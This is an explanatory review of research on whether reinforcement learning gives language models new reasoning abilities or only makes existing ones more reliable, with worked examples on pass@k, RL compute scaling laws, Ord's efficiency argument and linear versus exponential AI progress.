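Researchers usually try to separate the two causes with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems in a test.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves the first in 20% of its attempts and the second in 5%. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second.

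| | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.5% | 98% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

Someone who asks each question once will much prefer the trained model. But the base model can solve both problems, and after training it can solve only one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models and started the current dispute. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.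 In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers. These answers were no less likely than the ones the base model tends to write itself, although this check covered only two problems. They conclude that the training selects among lines of reasoning the base model can already produce.

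Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, but a model trained to imitate a stronger model's answers outperformed its base model however many attempts the two were given. The difference probably arises because reinforcement learning uses only the model's own attempts, so the model learns nothing from a problem on which they all fail. Reinforcement learning also makes common solutions more common, which can crowd out rare ones.

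In these experiments, the model received a problem, wrote one answer and got a score. Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might do more.

### Can longer training widen the range?

The best-known reply, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the range of problems the model could solve kept widening on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar tasks, but levelled off on others. So the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found is not inevitable.

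In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) examined twenty released models, including a later version of ProRL, and found little sign of new abilities. Yang gave each model and its base eight attempts per problem and divided the change in score into three parts. The first two came from changes in how often the model finished its answer within the length limit and how often its finished answers were right. The third was the number of problems that the trained model solved but the base model answered wrongly all eight times, minus the number for which the reverse was true.

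Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four tests in physics and mathematics. When the length limit gave the base model enough room to finish its answers, training mainly made correct answers more frequent. When it didn't, most of the change came from finishing more answers, and a longer limit let the base model make up most of that difference without further training. At the length limit used to train ProRL v2, finishing more answers accounted for the model's whole gain in physics.

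Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved. On the first 121, the base models got 56 more attempts and solved 87. Another 22 were no longer solved only by the trained models when Yang generated the answers again, and nine differed only in how the answer was written. The remaining three showed real differences in physics. The other 23 problems yielded two more, for a total of five out of 144.

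A further check used a language model to examine problems that the base model solved one to four times out of eight and the trained model solved more often. The language model identified 26 steps that determined whether an answer was right, and the base model had written every one of them in at least one attempt. In 17 of the 26 cases, even the base model's wrong attempts contained the step but failed to carry it through.

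However, Yang's strict definition excludes problems the base model never solved if it left any of its eight attempts unfinished. With those included, ProRL v2's net gain in new problems would be 6.7 points. The twenty models also came from only seven base models, all of which had already learned long-form reasoning. That may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

### Does a curriculum widen it further?

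Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to teach models to solve problems that ordinary reinforcement learning can't use. They let a model attempt each training problem 256 times and picked a few that it rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote solutions to these, and the original model learned to imitate them before ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated the process three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

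On three mathematics tests, the curriculum raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model's results separately, the base models left 538 problems unsolved. After training with the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

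The teacher's solutions may explain much of the gain. Each model received only 60 to 103 of them, but they contained reasoning from outside the model, and Yue and colleagues had already found that imitation can widen the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues don't report results for models trained only on the teacher's solutions, so we can't tell how much reinforcement learning contributed.

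The small average loss for ordinary reinforcement learning also hides large changes in both directions. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%. On another test, it lowered a Llama model's pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4%. Some of these changes may come from answers that reached the length limit before they were finished, which pass@k counts as wrong. A DeepSeek model designed for long reasoning solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts, which is suspiciously low.

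Extra help during training doesn't always lead to a new skill. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved, and tried five ways of supplying the physical set-up of each problem. The help changed what the model did in training, but didn't clearly improve its results on new problems beyond what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved. The experiment was small, so a larger one might still find a benefit.

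### Do agents gain more when they can look things up?

Repeated attempts can't replace interaction when one step depends on the result of another. For example, an agent that doesn't know a film's director or the director's nationality has to look up the director first and then search for that person's nationality. It can't do this if each attempt allows only one search, even with a thousand attempts.

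For this reason, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, introduced pass@(k,T), the chance that an agent solves a problem at least once in k attempts when each attempt allows at most T rounds of interaction with the environment. Varying k and T separately shows how much the agent gains from more attempts and how much from more interaction within each attempt. With T = 0, the measure is ordinary pass@k.

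One copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained by reinforcement learning on 200 questions that required a search tool. A second copy learned to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. For each type of problem, the table shows how many of 100 test problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts. Each version could search up to five times per attempt, except in mathematics, where it had no tool.

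| Type of problem | Base model | Reinforcement | Imitation | Gained and lost through reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 89 | 3 and 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 | 5 and 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 | 5 and 1 |

When the searches depended on each other, the trained agent did slightly worse than the base model on the first attempt, scoring 33.5% against 36.3%. It moved ahead at around four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics and programming.

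Reinforcement learning gained five questions and lost one on both dependent and independent searches, although Zhai and colleagues describe the first improvement as substantial and the second as small. The two kinds of search differ more clearly under imitation, which hurt only on dependent searches. Imitation seems to have made the model less flexible. In 64 attempts at a question, the agent trained by imitation tried an average of about 15 different sequences of searches, while the base model tried 40 and the agent trained by reinforcement learning tried 46.

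These counts are small. If each of the six changed questions had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, five or more would be gains about 11% of the time. Combining the two types of search question gives ten gains and two losses, and under the same assumption ten or more gains would occur about 2% of the time. The combined result makes chance in the test a less likely explanation, but it can't show whether another model or training run would improve in the same way.

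The analysis by Zhai and colleagues also suggests that the agent learned no radically new strategy. Both the base model and the trained agent stopped improving after two rounds of search, so training hadn't taught the agent to benefit from longer chains of searches. The researchers call the process "reweighting" because the model came to favour strategies it already had. In particular, it made better use of the text it found.

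*KARL* (2026) reports a similar improvement in agents that answer questions by searching. The best score among k attempts rose at every value of k tested, and the agents began to solve some training prompts they had never solved before. The researchers interpret these results as evidence that the agents gained a wider range of abilities. The newly solved prompts are weaker evidence than the rise at every k, because an agent may learn something specific to a prompt it practises on.

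### What changes inside the model?

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied this question by examining a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into features people can often interpret, such as one that is active at the start of a new reasoning step. They tracked the same features as a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to solve mathematics problems.

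Few features changed much, and those that grew stronger mostly concerned presentation, such as arithmetic symbols, breaks between steps and the markers around mathematical expressions. Du and colleagues then strengthened these features in the base model without any reinforcement learning. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% reached with reinforcement learning. Overall, they estimate that this adjustment recovers around 80% of the gain from training.

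In a test with a related model, the researchers collected 29 school-level mathematics problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next fragment of text, but got right after training. They then let the base model attempt each problem 64 times, with some randomness, and it solved all 29 at least once. It could already solve these problems fairly often, succeeding in 23.5% of single random attempts. This is good evidence that training made the model more reliable on them, but it can't show what happens with much harder problems.

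After 2,000 further training steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even with the format ignored, which the researchers consider a modest gain in reasoning. The gain could still be in reliability, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether the base model would have solved the additional problems in repeated attempts.

Verma (2026) takes the same view as Yue and colleagues in a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". The chapter is part of *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, an account of training runs on one or a few graphics chips.

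### What a rare success proves

When a base model solves a problem once in hundreds of attempts, it may have guessed. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picks numbers at random has about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's rare correct answers. Of 25 very difficult but solvable problems in a school mathematics test, the model produced at least one sound solution to 24. It did the same for five of the six hardest AIME problems it solved, excluding one unclear case. The programming results followed the same pattern, and it is very hard to write a program that passes a full set of tests by guessing. Guessing may explain some of the base models' successes, but probably not the main result.

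It is equally risky to assume that a problem is beyond a model because every attempt failed. Cai and colleagues give a formula for this. If K independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/K)

A model that fails every attempt at a question could still have a success rate, at 95% confidence, as high as about 31% after eight failures, 4.6% after 64 and 1.2% after 256. This helps explain why so many of Yang's apparent discoveries disappeared when the base models had more attempts. With a few hundred attempts, the base model in Zhai and colleagues' study may also have solved the five questions of each type that the agent gained.

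There is also a theoretical argument for a ceiling. According to the survey, standard reinforcement learning can't teach a model to produce an output whose probability was exactly zero at the start. But a language model normally gives a tiny probability to almost any text, including proofs that nobody has written. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain the right reasoning, given an astronomical number of attempts. The practical limit is therefore what the model can find with the attempts available.

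An ability that appears once in a million attempts is new for practical purposes once it becomes dependable. Making a million attempts at every task is impractical, and many kinds of work have no automatic check to pick out the one that succeeded.

A model can also gain such an ability by becoming more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, and a model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time. The model can now do work that was practically impossible before, though it may not have learned any new steps.

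Training on that task directly would fail, because the model would almost never earn a reward. The model would complete a five-step version about 3% of the time, which is often enough to learn from, and it could then move on to longer versions. An environment with tasks of increasing length could therefore train a model to do tasks well beyond those it could initially complete in any realistic number of attempts.

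### Agents that start with nothing

Game-playing agents show that reinforcement learning can create abilities. AlphaGo Zero and the hide-and-seek agents of Baker and colleagues learned their skills without a pretrained model or examples of human play.

Go also shows why the argument from zero probability is weak. A player that moves at random has some chance of playing a perfect game. If it chooses among 200 legal moves on each of 100 turns, it has a 1 in 10^230 chance of playing any particular sequence. If we said that this player already has the ability and that training only brings it out, the word "ability" would have no useful meaning.

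In Go self-play, two equally weak copies of a program play each other and one of them wins, so the program can learn from the first game. Most environments for language models lack this advantage. In tasks such as software repair, the first successes depend on pretraining, which makes it hard to tell which abilities came from the environment.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning can help create abilities but does not credit it alone. On this view, a reward that only makes rare answers more common brings out an existing ability, while creating a new one requires search, interaction or new information that changes what the model can generate. Richer environments can supply all three, so this account supports the case for them.

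### Which environments can add abilities?

The evidence that training creates new abilities is weakest for collections of familiar problems that each need a single answer. Pretraining data already includes a great deal of school and contest mathematics, and reinforcement learning on such problems mostly makes models more reliable. Adding thousands of similar problems would probably have the same effect.

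Environments that return information the model lacks look more promising, because the agent can use each result to decide what to do next. The search experiments are early evidence for this, though their gains were modest. The agent may still depend on the environment for its new ability. In Zhai and colleagues' study, for example, practice with the search tool did not improve the agent's overall performance in mathematics when it worked without the tool.

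Tasks that lead gradually from what a model can do to what it can't are also good candidates for creating new abilities. Walkers trained with POET learned to cross obstacle courses that walkers trained directly on those courses couldn't. Opponents that improve with the agent can provide a similar progression, as in Go. Unfamiliar tasks also leave more to learn, which may be why ProRL widened the range of problems the model could solve in some of them.

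Most of these studies used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and none compared copies of the same model trained in few and many environments over hundreds of attempts. The closest evidence comes from Sancaktar and colleagues, who found that a model trained in four programming environments instead of one solved more contest problems within ten attempts, but not on the first. Variety may help a model keep a wider range of solutions, but ten attempts are too few to show that it gained solutions the base model lacked.

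## How quickly do the gains shrink as training grows?

Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes a model more reliable, each further gain tends to need more computing than the last. Researchers describe this slowdown with formulas to predict from a short training run what a much longer one would achieve. The two formulas in common use give nearly the same results for early training, but only one includes a ceiling on performance.

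### An S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed the formula with a ceiling:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the amount of computing spent on reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for one hour). R(C) is the share of attempts at test problems that succeed after that much training. R0 is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited computing. Cmid is the amount of computing that brings half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

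Suppose R0 is 0.20, A is 0.70 and B is 1. At Cmid, the model has made half of its possible gain of 0.50, so it scores 0.45. It scores about 0.655 with ten times as much computing and about 0.695 with a hundred times as much. The first tenfold increase therefore adds about 20 percentage points, the second adds about 4, and a third would add less than half a point.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing this formula and comparing training methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that solved mathematics problems. They regularly tested the model on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the curve to the first half of their longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, and the second half followed it closely. The fitted ceiling was 0.645.

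A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave much less stable forecasts than the S-shaped curve. When the researchers fitted one to the same run from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it implied a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered that ceiling to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times.

The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so A is the ceiling for one model and one training method on one kind of problem. A model that reached it could still have a lot to learn about other kinds of problems.

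### What raises the ceiling?

The table shows how changes to the standard method, called ScaleRL, affected the ceiling and the computing needed for half the gain. A token is a fragment of text, and a batch is the set of attempts the model learns from in one update.

| Change | Ceiling A | GPU-hours for half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
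| Batches of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |
| Coding problems added, score on mathematics | 0.595 | 2,896 |

Three repetitions of the standard run suggested an error margin of about 0.02 for A, the ceiling on performance. Longer answers and larger batches raised the ceiling by more than that, but they slowed early progress so much that a short trial would have made them look like mistakes. The larger model did best, overtaking the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the computing.

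Other choices, such as how to average the training signal over attempts, mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling.

One of the biggest improvements came from fixing rounding errors, which made the software that generated the attempts and the software that updated the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. Using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A different loss function (the quantity that training tries to minimise) also raised it considerably. But these improvements overlap. When Khatri and colleagues removed either one from the finished method, the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling hardly changed.

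A training curve may level off because of the model's size, a limit on the length of its answers or a numerical fault. A plateau is therefore weak evidence that the environment can't produce further gains.

### A straight line through the same data

The second formula is a straight line when computing is on a logarithmic scale:

R(C) = Rref + S × log10(C/Cref)

Cref is any convenient amount of computing, Rref is the score at that amount, and S is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in computing. This log-linear law has no ceiling.

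Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used the straight line in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, which studies small language models that play chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them on puzzles by reinforcement learning. They derived the straight line from the S-shaped curve, since a short stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight. They preferred the line because most of their runs hadn't begun to level off, and nobody can reliably estimate a ceiling from such runs.

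The earlier example shows how similar the two laws can look. At Cmid, the slope of the S-shaped curve is (A − R0) × B × ln(10)/4, or about 0.29 for each tenfold increase in compute. The table compares the curve with a straight line of that slope.

| Computing, as a multiple of Cmid | S-shaped law | Log-linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.367 | 0.363 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.537 |
| 10 | 0.655 | 0.738 |
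| 100 | 0.695 | 1.026 |

Between half of Cmid and twice Cmid, the two differ by less than half a percentage point, which would be hard to detect in a real run. At ten times Cmid they differ by 8 points. At a hundred times Cmid, the straight line gives an impossible success rate of 103%. A straight line must therefore stop fitting eventually for any score with a maximum, but we can't infer from this when that will happen or how high the ceiling is.

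Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two laws in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, where the laws were often almost indistinguishable, and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing. After step 200, the copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the copy trained on both subjects levelled off as the S-shaped law predicts.

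Cheng and colleagues say that the plateau usually appears only late in training, far beyond what most researchers can afford. They note that Meta has also reported log-linear gains for its Muse Spark model. Their test can't show which law is better in the long run, because it covers only a doubling of computing and one run for each mixture of problems. Both laws also predicted coding and planning scores less reliably than mathematics scores.

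How quickly the gains appear to shrink also depends on the scale used to measure them. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) measured agents by Elo, the rating system used for chess players. Elo rose in a straight line with the logarithm of computing, which allowed reliable forecasts for up to a hundred times more computing. An Elo rating has no maximum, so it can keep rising where a percentage would have to level off. But even if the line stays straight, it takes ten times as much computing to add the same number of points again.

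The slope of the line and the height of the ceiling depend partly on pretraining. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, models that were better at predicting human chess moves after pretraining scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models with more pretraining data improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern in mathematics. Only the 20-million-parameter chess models had enough data to estimate a ceiling, and among them better pretraining also went with a higher ceiling.

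### Does a wider set of environments raise the ceiling?

No one appears to have directly tested whether training in more environments raises the ceiling on a model's performance. An experimenter would have to train some copies of a model in a few environments and others in many, continue until both groups stop improving, and then compare them on the same unfamiliar tasks. Cost is a serious obstacle, as Wang and colleagues found even for a much smaller comparison.

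The closest experiment is by He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They increased the number of environments 32-fold while keeping the number of updates at 1,000. Their measure of failure, L, is the negative logarithm of the success rate, and they fitted it with

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

where D is the number of environments, K is a constant, and L∞ is the failure that would remain with unlimited environments. In the main experiment α was 0.41, so doubling the number of environments removed about 25% of the avoidable failure. The same formula gave about 16% for doubling the number of tasks and 7% for doubling the number of attempts at each task.

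These results show that variety makes a fixed amount of training more productive. L∞ is the limit for unlimited environments with a fixed amount of training, while A is the limit for unlimited training in fixed environments. More environments could therefore lower the failure rate after 1,000 updates without changing it after a million.

The environments in the main experiment were also all versions of one Python programming tool, differing only in details such as whether the tool remembered earlier commands. In other experiments, He and colleagues varied whole code repositories, applications and websites, and found a similar benefit from each doubling. Changing only the content, such as giving the agent a new mathematics problem with the same tool, helped very little.

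They also found that adding tasks brought almost no improvement when there were few environments, which is closer to evidence of a ceiling. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports something similar for an agent that plans trips. Its success rate rose from 37.5% to 49.9% when the number of training tasks increased from 100 to 1,000, but 2,000 tasks raised it only to 50.8% and made the agent worse at other kinds of work.

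Other results also suggest that new environments can move a plateau. Zeng and colleagues used them to get a stalled model improving again. When Sancaktar and colleagues trained a model in only one programming environment, it began to overfit the easy problems, which harmed its results on harder ones. The copy trained in four environments didn't have this problem.

But adding a second subject hasn't raised the ceiling in the first. Khatri and colleagues found a mathematics ceiling of 0.595 with coding problems and 0.610 without them, a difference within their error margin. In Cheng and colleagues' study, only the copy trained on both subjects levelled off. Both studies used single-answer problems, so they can't show what would happen with hundreds of environments that require many steps.

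On the evidence so far, more environments probably raise the best score a model can reach on a broad test, because they let it practise skills that a narrow set never requires. There is much less reason to think that they raise the limit on a skill the model has already practised thoroughly.

### Ten thousand times more training

The philosopher Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, believes that improving language models through reinforcement learning takes a very large amount of computing. In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025), he compares it with using more computing for inference, which means running the finished model, usually to generate more reasoning before it answers. He estimates that 10,000 times more computing for reinforcement learning yields about the same gain as 100 times more for inference.

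Ord's main data come from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show scores on the AIME mathematics contest. With 100 times more inference, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about four tenfold increases in training, compared with two in inference. Ord found a broadly similar pattern in the training curve of a later model, o3, and in comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5.

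Ord attributed the rapid progress of the first reasoning models to their low starting point. For example, Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Using ten times as much for reinforcement learning would have raised the total by about a third. A second tenfold increase would have more than tripled that new total, and a third tenfold increase would have multiplied the total by about eight again. Ord therefore expected such increases to become impractical soon. Most further gains would then depend on models writing ever longer chains of reasoning, which users have to pay for each time they use the model.

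The ScaleRL results support part of this argument. Longer answers raised the ceiling on performance, so some of the benefit of training depends on letting the model think for longer.

### How much can a model learn from one rollout?

Ord offers a possible explanation in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025). During pretraining, a model learns from every token it tries to predict. Ord estimates that each token provides at most 16 bits of information at first and about 3 bits later, when the model can already guess much of the text. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives any feedback.

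If the model succeeds with probability p, the score provides on average

H(p) = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail reward gives an agent at most 1 bit of information per rollout (one attempt at a task), reached when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 2%, which some developers consider high enough for training, it gives 0.14 bits. A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, and a rollout of a million tokens at most a millionth of a bit per token. The agent learns less from each hour of computing as tasks become longer and more realistic.

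Ord accepts that these are upper limits on what a model could learn and don't measure what it does learn. Information also varies in usefulness. For programming, knowing whether a fix worked is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a careless internet comment.

A grader can also provide more information by giving partial credit, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few bits per rollout. He and colleagues tested something similar by adding at least three intermediate checks to each attempt. This made each attempt worth 1.4 to 2.1 attempts with only a final score. The gain is useful but tiny compared with the gap Ord describes.

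Ord suggests that reinforcement learning succeeds despite this gap because it teaches narrow skills in depth. Pretraining covers everything from particle physics to fashion, so a better pretrained model usually improves even in areas its developers never thought about. Ord expects fewer of these unplanned improvements as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. He gives the example of DeepMind's early game-playing systems, where practice at one Atari game usually made it harder for an agent to learn another.

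If he is right, the laboratories will gain less than they hope from training general problem-solving skills. Xi and colleagues found weak transfer between environments, which fits his hypothesis. But a small amount of information can have wide effects if it leads a pretrained model to use a general habit, such as checking its work, more often.

### Are the returns really so poor?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, but questions his estimate. OpenAI removed the numbers from the computing axis of its o1 charts, and there are few data points, so small errors in reading them can change the estimate a lot. With the rounded scores above, for example, the required increase in training is about 4,300-fold instead of 10,000-fold.

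Better methods can also make the slope steeper. Epoch AI points out that ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as an older method, GRPO, for each tenfold increase in computing, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. It also suggests that better and more diverse environments have probably raised the returns since then. That would be important evidence for richer environments, but the companies haven't published data to confirm it.

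Epoch AI also argues that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

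This weakens Ord's claim that expensive inference will remain a burden, but we can infer little from it about the returns to further training. The newest abilities can be expensive even if last year's have become cheap. Epoch AI also warns that small, cheap models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

A mathematical objection applies to the link between Ord's two papers. Suppose reinforcement learning always needs k times as much computing as a more efficient method that follows the log-linear law. To find its score, we replace C with C/k:

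R = Rref + S × log10(C/Cref) − S × log10(k)

The last term is constant, so it lowers the line without making it less steep. Even if k is a million, each tenfold increase in computing adds S. A constant shortage of information therefore can't explain why the slope in OpenAI's chart was so shallow, and Ord has accepted this.

The slope becomes shallower only if the inefficiency grows during training, which happens when rollouts get longer. Suppose their length increases in proportion to the number of rollouts completed so far. Total compute then grows with the square of that number, so 100 times as much compute produces only 10 times as many rollouts. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of rollouts, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be if rollout length stayed constant.

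Developers could limit the length of rollouts, but in the ScaleRL experiments shorter answers also meant a lower performance ceiling. Overfitting may also cause a shallow slope, because repeated practice on the same problems improves test results less and less. New tasks and environments could reduce the overfitting.

### What have recent results shown?

The scores reported since September 2026 don't look like a general slowdown. For example, the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores up to GPT-6 Astra is much larger than most people would expect from a method close to its limit. But Ord's forecast is about where the gains come from, which these scores don't show. OpenAI hasn't published how much reinforcement learning Astra received, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much each tenfold increase in that training improved the model. Astra's score also depended heavily on the harness, so training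 alone can't account for it.

The October studies don't settle the question either. The mathematics run by Cheng et al. kept improving along a straight line, but only up to twice the original computing. According to He et al., dividing a budget better among environments, tasks and attempts can make computing up to 1.7 times as productive. That would help a developer, but it makes up for only a small part of a 10,000-fold increase.

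To test Ord's forecast properly, a laboratory would have to publish scores for several versions of one model that differed only in the amount of reinforcement learning, with the same token limit per answer. If scores kept rising substantially, training itself would be making the model better. If they rose only when the limit was lifted, Ord would be right that most of the gain requires extra computation every time the model is used.

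## What separates a one-off gain from exponential growth?

A jump in test scores can mean that progress has become faster, or only that scores have moved to a higher level. Economists distinguish between the two. Suppose a country's income grows by 2% a year, and a reform makes its workers 10% more productive. Income rises by an extra 10% while the reform takes hold and then grows by 2% a year again. This is a *level effect*, or one-off gain. A reform that permanently raised growth from 2% to 3% would have a *growth effect*. After 35 years, income would be about 40% higher than without the reform, and the gap would still be widening.

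A one-off gain can look like faster growth while it is arriving. If the extra 10% takes five years to arrive, income grows by about 4% a year during that time. Someone who saw only those five years might conclude that the growth rate had doubled.

Richer training environments could produce either a one-off gain or exponential growth. A laboratory that trains models on code repositories and adds web shops and spreadsheets may get a better model and then improve at its old pace, or it may improve faster from then on.

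### Adding up the gains

Suppose a model scores 100 on a scale with no maximum, and its developer repeatedly enriches the training environments. The first enrichment adds 10 points. The table shows what happens if each later one adds 0.6 times as much as the one before, another 10 points, or 10% of the current score.

| Enrichments | Shrinking gains | Equal gains | Proportional gains |
|---|---|---|---|
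| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 123.1 | 150 | 161.1 |
| 10 | 124.8 | 200 | 259.4 |
| 50 | 125.0 | 600 | 11,739 |

If each gain is 0.6 times the one before, as in 10, 6, 3.6 and so on, the total never passes 25. Multiplying the whole series by 0.6 gives the same series without its first term, so 0.4 times the full sum is 10, and the sum is 25. Equal gains produce linear growth, and gains proportional to the current level produce exponential growth. A single enrichment isn't enough to tell which of these three patterns is occurring.

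Shrinking gains don't always lead to a ceiling. If successive enrichments added 10 points, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, the total would eventually pass any number, but reaching 100 points would take more than 12,000 enrichments.

### Exponential effort, linear results

A developer could also keep doubling the number of environments. If the number doubles every year, effort grows exponentially, but the score may not.

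Under a power law with a ceiling, each doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining gap. If the gap is 25 points and each doubling removes 40% of it, the yearly gains are 10, 6, 3.6 and so on, as in the shrinking series. He and colleagues found a slower version of this pattern. Under a log-linear law, each doubling adds the same number of points, so the score rises in a straight line.

Under the log-linear law, the score grows exponentially only if the number of environments grows faster than exponentially. If each doubling adds 10 points, a developer who wants to gain 10, 20, 40 and 80 points in successive years must multiply the number of environments by 2, 4, 16 and then 256. Doubling the environments every year produces exponential growth only if the score rises in proportion to some power of their number. For example, if quadrupling the environments doubled the score, doubling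 them every year would double the score every two years.

Exponential improvements in computer hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The philosopher David Thorstad cites this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. According to Harris's *Summary* of that paper, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 25 doublings.

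### Two measures of the same progress

Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that an AI completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate and 8-fold at the four-month rate.

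By contrast, Epoch AI reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards.

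The two trends are compatible. A horizon that doubles every four months doubles three times a year, so its logarithm rises in a straight line. Epoch AI uses that logarithm when it compares METR's figures with other measures.

A change in the rate of progress is more informative than the shape of the curve. Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% that October. It notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. It also reports that the best models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, but most of these models, which range from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025), are older.

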